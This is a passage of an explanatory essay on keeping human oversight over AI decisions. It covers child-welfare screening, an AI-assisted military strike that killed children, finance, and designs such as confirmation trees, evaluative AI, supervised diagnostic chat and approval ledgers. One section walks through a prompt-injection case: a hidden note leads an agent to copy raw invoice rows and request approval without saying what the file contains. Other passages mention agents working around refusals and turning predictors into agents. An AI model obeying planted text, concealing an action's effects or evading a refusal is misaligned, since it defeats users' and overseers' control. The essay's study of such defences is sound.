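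Because of the fault, the researchers could compare reports that had received similar scores, some correctly and some by mistake, and see whether staff treated them differently. The staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, which gave them a way to notice a wrong score. The Polish clerks may not have had one, because they were working from the same interview as the computer.

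Even here, the records don't show whether children were safer, because nobody knows what staff would have found in the families they didn't investigate. Researchers can partly address this by simulating a different decision rule. In a 2022 study of the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. This is evidence that staff reduced the disparity, but it doesn't show which of the extra investigations would have protected a child.

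### The strike on a school in Minab

Outsiders can conclude little when the records are secret, as in a contested case from the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the US company Palantir, had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

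Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

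A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to assess the school, because many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets long before. Outdated intelligence could have misled officers even without AI. If Amodei is right that a human made the final decision, a human had formal authority but not necessarily effective control. To judge that, investigators would need to know what the system recommended, what the officer saw, how long she had and whether the warnings reached her.

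### How organisations rank the aims

Organisations that buy AI have to weigh these demands against each other. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who worked with AI in finance, most of them in Europe. They asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with the rules, cost and speed.

Interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system has to meet before anything else matters. Some ranked compliance low, but only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding mostly determined whether staff would use a system. One developer recalled showing colleagues feature-importance charts for a credit model, which they couldn't follow because they were used to simpler statistics. He translated the charts into plain descriptions of how each factor affected the score. Another interviewee used a language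 model for such translations, and a third warned that a language model's explanations might have little to do with the actual input.

Explanation and compliance overlap in this ranking. One consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability wouldn't get approval. Two people at a European bank believed that their supervisors banned opaque models from decision-making. The developer with the charts worked in Asia, where his team's opaque model helped the bank expand its credit card business by 40%. These are individual accounts, and Evite and colleagues deliberately avoided drawing statistics from them, but they suggest that some banks explain their models mainly because a regulator requires it.

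Human decision-making wasn't one of the five goals offered as options, so the interviews can't show how much these professionals value it. The omission still reveals something about how people frame the problem, because a bank can meet all five goals with a system that no employee ever overrules.

Some financial regulators have doubts about relying on an individual reviewer. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important. This resembles Green's institutional approach because the bank is answerable for its system regardless of how many people approve the system's decisions.

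Credit scoring is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, so from December 2027 a bank that uses AI for it will need, in addition to overall accountability, overseers with the competence, training and authority to intervene. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how to provide such overseers. She also recounts a report that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for getting AI to do the grading.

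## Designs meant to meet all three aims

A law can require a competent overseer, but whether she can do the job depends largely on how designers divide the work between her and the AI. Some designs change what the AI produces, either by using an interpretable model or by adding a separate model that rewrites a capable model's solution. Others change the person's role, for example by setting when she sees the AI's answer or which decisions reach her.

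### Independent judgement first

A radiologist who sees the AI's finding before she decides has to judge both the knee and the AI. With a hybrid confirmation tree, she judges only the knee:

1. A radiologist reads the scan without seeing the AI's finding.
2. The AI reads the same scan.
3. If they agree, the hospital accepts their finding.
4. If they disagree, a second radiologist reads the scan and settles it.

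For a yes-or-no finding, this is a majority vote in which the hospital calls the third voter only when it needs one.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the tree on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They paired people who had judged the same cases without AI, worked out what the tree would have decided, and compared that with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

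The design needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so it took more labour than using one person with an AI adviser, but less than a vote among people alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper on the design, found it up to 10 points more accurate than a human majority vote, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

The two arrangements differ in what happens after a disagreement:

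| | Person with AI advice ends up right | Second person in the tree is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People with an adviser mostly kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend, so she sided with a correct AI twice as often. She also sided with a wrong AI more often, because hard cases tend to mislead both people and AI. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. The tree therefore gained nearly 8 points where the AI was right and lost about 4 where it was wrong.

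Whether the tree also beats the AI alone depends on how independent the errors are. If both radiologists are right 90% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time and all their errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 98.1%

The three terms cover the scans where the first radiologist and the AI are both right, where only the radiologist is right, and where only the AI is right. The second radiologist would read 14% of the scans. But if she settled disagreements only as well as the people in the ten datasets (71% and 47%), accuracy would be 94.4%, slightly below the AI's. Radiologists would probably do better, since many of those people were amateurs. Even with independent errors, an AI that is right more than about 98.8% of the time would be more accurate than the tree, because the two radiologists would wrongly overrule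 it more often than they would correct it.

Explaining the AI's advice didn't eliminate the tree's advantage in accuracy. The tree was more accurate than 11 of 16 versions of AI support with explanations and less accurate than three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people could barely detect without help.

Because Berger and colleagues recombined old judgements, they couldn't observe whether a radiologist becomes careless when she knows a colleague will settle disagreements. The comparison also favours the tree somewhat, because people with an adviser never got a second human opinion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, gives some separate support for judging first. It reports that clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

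The tree leaves the AI unexplained. A patient can still get a real reason for her report, because at least one radiologist reached the final finding unaided. But neither radiologist weighs the AI's finding against what she knows about the patient, and the second radiologist and the AI may together overrule the first. If the hospital lets the first radiologist change the result afterwards, it brings back the overrides that the tree was meant to avoid. A radiologist still reads every scan, so the design saves no labour compared with having one radiologist and no AI, though the reading keeps that radiologist in practice.

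### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a design called evaluative AI, in which the AI supplies evidence and usually withholds its own answer. The AI filters out unlikely options or suggests new ones. A radiologist, for example, then picks a possibility, such as a torn ligament, and asks for the evidence for and against it. She decides which possibilities to examine and in what order.

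Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that gives each piece of evidence a weight:

weight = log (chance of the evidence if the option is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose fluid around the knee appears on 80% of scans with a tear and 20% of those without one. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm gives the fluid a weight of +2 in favour of a tear. Suppose smooth-looking fibres appear on 10% of scans with a tear and 50% of those without. The ratio is 0.2, so their weight is about −2.3. If the odds of a tear were 1 to 4 before anyone looked at the scan, the fluid makes them even and the fibres then lower them to 1 to 5.

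Adding the weights is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. If fluid and swelling are two signs of the same thing, the sum counts it twice. Radiologists made this mistake with AI predictions in the chest X-ray experiment.

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

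| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| Only the evidence for the hidden prediction | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 75.6% | 53.3% |

Giving people evidence on every option widened the gap between right and wrong predictions from 8 points to 22. They took no longer to answer, and the probabilities they gave were also more accurate.

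Testing with an AI that is wrong half the time favors any design that makes people agree with the AI less. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would be right in about 78% to 79% of cases when given a recommendation and 72% to 74% when given evidence on every option. Withholding an accurate AI's answer can therefore make people less accurate overall.

Evidence presented without a recommendation can also mislead people. For one expensive house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive, and everyone in a follow-up experiment chose "medium".

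A second test was less favourable. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people used 20 facts about a stranger, such as age and education, to estimate the chance that the stranger earned more than the median income. Their score was the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Help | Score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
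|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, partly because each person judged only four strangers, but the extra time was not. Control over what to look at is central to Miller's proposal, yet only 63% of those who could request evidence opened the evidence for both sides every time. Kornowicz also points out that the AI was hardly better than the participants, so they had little to gain from it.

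Miller designed the approach for experts, but neither experiment used them. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Compared with no AI, a display that organized the patient's information didn't significantly improve their decisions. Adding a recommendation to the display did, even though some recommendations were wrong. But the difference between the two displays wasn't significant, so the result doesn't establish that the recommendation caused the improvement. Some clinicians used the recommendations to check themselves, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias a decision.

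Evaluative AI suits slower decisions better. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, argues that the extra effort it takes is worthwhile when the stakes are high and there is time to explore, though people may prefer a simple recommendation. Patients may also prefer evaluative AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a consultation trusted the decision less if an AI had suggested a diagnosis to the doctor than if it had supplied only analyses or images.

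The design protects the radiologist's judgement but gives up some capability. Its explanations are only as faithful as the method that produces them. The predictions of house prices and incomes came from simple models, whose evidence follows directly from their formulas. An AI that reads scans with a neural network would need a less reliable post-hoc method to list the evidence.

### Divided roles in medicine

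Another way to keep a decision with a physician is to give the AI the work that leads up to it. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language-model system that interviews patients by text. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a version that may not give a patient individual medical advice:

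1. AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions that help to separate them.
2. A second AI program checks each reply before the patient sees it and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice.
3. AMIE writes a medical note with the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits what she likes, and either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient herself.

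The physician can do her part hours later, so she doesn't have to sit through the interview. She remains accountable for the advice.

Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, one of primary care physicians with less than five years' experience and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, conducted interviews under the same ban on advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes. Independent physicians rated AMIE's interviews, summaries, diagnoses and plans above those of both groups, and the final decisions made after reviewing AMIE's work were also better. Reviewing AMIE's work took less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

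The human groups were working in an unfamiliar way, since physicians don't normally interview patients without giving any advice. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants beat the physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of interview. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

The improvement in final decisions also doesn't measure how much the reviewing physicians contributed, because better drafts would lead to better decisions even if the physicians approved them unread. A physician can use the transcript to check that the note matches what the patient said, but she has to call the patient to find out how they would have answered a question AMIE didn't ask.

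A later clinical study involved real patients and divided the work differently. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers. The patients' physicians received the transcript and a summary. A separate supervising physician watched each chat live, ready to stop it if they saw a risk of harm, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. No supervisor had to stop a chat.

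Eight weeks later, researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians in the quality of diagnoses or the safety of treatment plans. The physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

These figures support further trials more than a claim of equal skill. The physicians saw AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses, so their diagnoses weren't independent of it, and the list may also have influenced the final diagnosis on the patient's record. The study had no comparison group and excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. Because a physician watched every chat, the study also couldn't test whether later review is safe or saves time.

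The supervised version of AMIE does less for faithful explanation than for the other two aims. Its note gives medical reasons for a diagnosis that a physician can judge, but those reasons may not be what led the system to the diagnosis. Keeping responsibility for the decision with the physician depends on her having time to check the note.

### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate what is true or what would happen but have no ability to pursue goals. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data. The other would answer questions by combining the predictions of those theories, giving more weight to the more likely theories.

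Suppose a hospital asks such a system whether merging two files could seriously harm a patient. One theory, with a 70% chance of being right, is that both files belong to the same person, in which case the risk of harm is 0.1%. The other, with a 30% chance, is that they belong to different people, in which case the risk is 20%. The combined estimate is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 20%, or about 6%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 0.1% and leave out nearly all of the risk.

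Bengio and colleagues suggest using these estimates as a guardrail for AI agents. The software would block any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit that people have set. The other main use is scientific research, where the AI would propose theories and experiments, and people would carry out the experiments.

The theories are also meant to serve as explanations, and they would be faithful if the answer really came from them. But nobody can list and weigh every possible theory about a hospital, so a neural network would have to approximate the calculation. Its approximation might not match the theories it displays. Some accurate theories may also be too long for anyone to read.

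In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not test a complete system, so the case for the design rests on argument.

The best-known objection to this kind of design is older than the proposal. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues roughly as follows:

1. A tool AI only gives advice, so a person has to read it and act on it, which is slow and expensive.
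2. An agent acts on its own conclusions, so users who want results will prefer it.
3. An agent can also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time.
4. Agents will therefore displace tools wherever the two compete.

The popularity of coding agents supports the second premise. People give up a good deal of control for convenience, for example by turning off approval requests. The third premise is a more serious problem for Bengio's plan, because a system that can't choose its own experiments may learn more slowly than one that can.

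The guardrail is a partial answer because it lets users keep their agents. A company would still have to accept delays and blocked actions, and a competitor could set a looser limit. If governments required guardrails, as they require brakes on cars, adoption would not depend on preferences alone. There is also a technical loophole, because anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action.

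A Scientist AI leaves the choice of action to people, which helps them keep formal authority. Their effective control is less certain, because a person who can't assess a 6% estimate has to rely on it. When the system works as a guardrail, the person's main decision is where to set the limit.

### Human authority over goals, limits and irreversible steps

For agents that act, the most realistic arrangement described earlier is for people to decide the goal, the limits, the plan and any irreversible steps. This works only if people can intervene without stopping all of the agent's work.

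Herrmann distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop and a permanent change of settings. An intervention is temporary, and the system resumes normal work after a set time or when the situation changes. For example, if a surgeon called in sick, the hospital's appointments manager could pause the agent for an hour, move that surgeon's patients herself, or forbid the agent to move any urgent patient until midnight. The ban would end automatically, so she wouldn't have to remember to lift it.

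To support this, the screen has to show her the relevant part of the process, suggest changes she could make and let her undo them. Herrmann thinks interventions should be rare, because a system that needs constant correction should be reconfigured or replaced. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment. Its weakness is that she has to notice the problem first, while the agent is taking hundreds of actions an hour.

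An approval request can help with that if it describes what the action would complete. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note hidden in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor without saying what it contains.

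The proposed Cumulative Consent Ledger records every action and tracks which files the agent made from which others. When the agent asks for approval, the user sees her original instruction, the exact action and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. She can open the records behind that statement. The software never relies on the agent's own account.

In a test, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

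| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged as a consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information improved results further, with a reduction of about 8 points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When violations depended on several linked steps, the volunteers did equally badly with the last two screens. Half the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand.

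The tracking software was more effective when it blocked actions itself. In 120 attacks on each of two agents, it cut the runs that ended in a forbidden action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. It therefore makes sense to let software enforce the limits it can check and to save human attention for cases where its records are incomplete.

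The consequence statement describes recorded events that the user can check, so she can refuse to let the agent send the file even though the statement doesn't explain why it was going to. When people decide whether to approve an action, a true account of what will happen can give them much of what they usually expect from an explanation of the model.

All of this assumes that the agent respects a refusal instead of looking for another route. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the hospital's agent can't free an operating slot without cancelling an urgent appointment, it should report that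 it failed.

The code openly gives up some capability, and in that example the loss is easy to justify. It is harder to justify when the rule is a bad one, such as a form that rejects foreign phone numbers, leaving a patient without an appointment. Someone then has to read the agent's failure reports and correct the rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore describes what the company wants, and there is no evidence yet that models trained on it would comply. An agent could also break the code by using a workaround without recognizing it as one.

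### How the designs compare

In the table, "evidence" marks entries based on an experiment or data, and "argument" marks entries based on reasoning about the design.

| Design | Capability | Faithful explanation | Decision responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid confirmation tree | More accurate than people with AI advice (evidence); can fall below a very strong AI (argument) | None for the AI, though a radiologist can give her own reasons (argument) | People judge unaided, but nobody weighs the AI's finding (argument) |
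| Evaluative AI | Better decisions in one test, no clear gain in another (evidence); wastes a strong AI's answer (argument) | Faithful for simple models, doubtful for neural networks (argument) | People followed fewer wrong predictions in one test (evidence) |
| Physician-supervised AMIE | Better final decisions than with human interviewers, in simulations (evidence) | Medical reasons that a physician can check, but that may not have produced the diagnosis (argument) | Physician keeps formal authority; effective control depends on her time (argument) |
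| Scientist AI | Gives up acting, and may learn more slowly than agents (argument) | Faithful if the displayed theories really produce the answer (argument) | People choose the action or set the risk limit (argument) |
| Temporary intervention | Agent keeps working around the change (argument) | Needs some account of what the system is doing (argument) | Strong if the person notices the problem in time (argument) |
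| Approval that shows consequences | Blocking software cost a few legitimate tasks (evidence) | Checkable account of effects, none of the agent's reasons (argument) | Far fewer harmful approvals than with a short description (evidence); advantage over a full log uncertain (evidence) |
| Microsoft's draft code | Accepts failed tasks (argument) | Failing openly reveals that a rule got in the way, not how the model reasoned (argument) | Puts human control first, if models comply (argument) |
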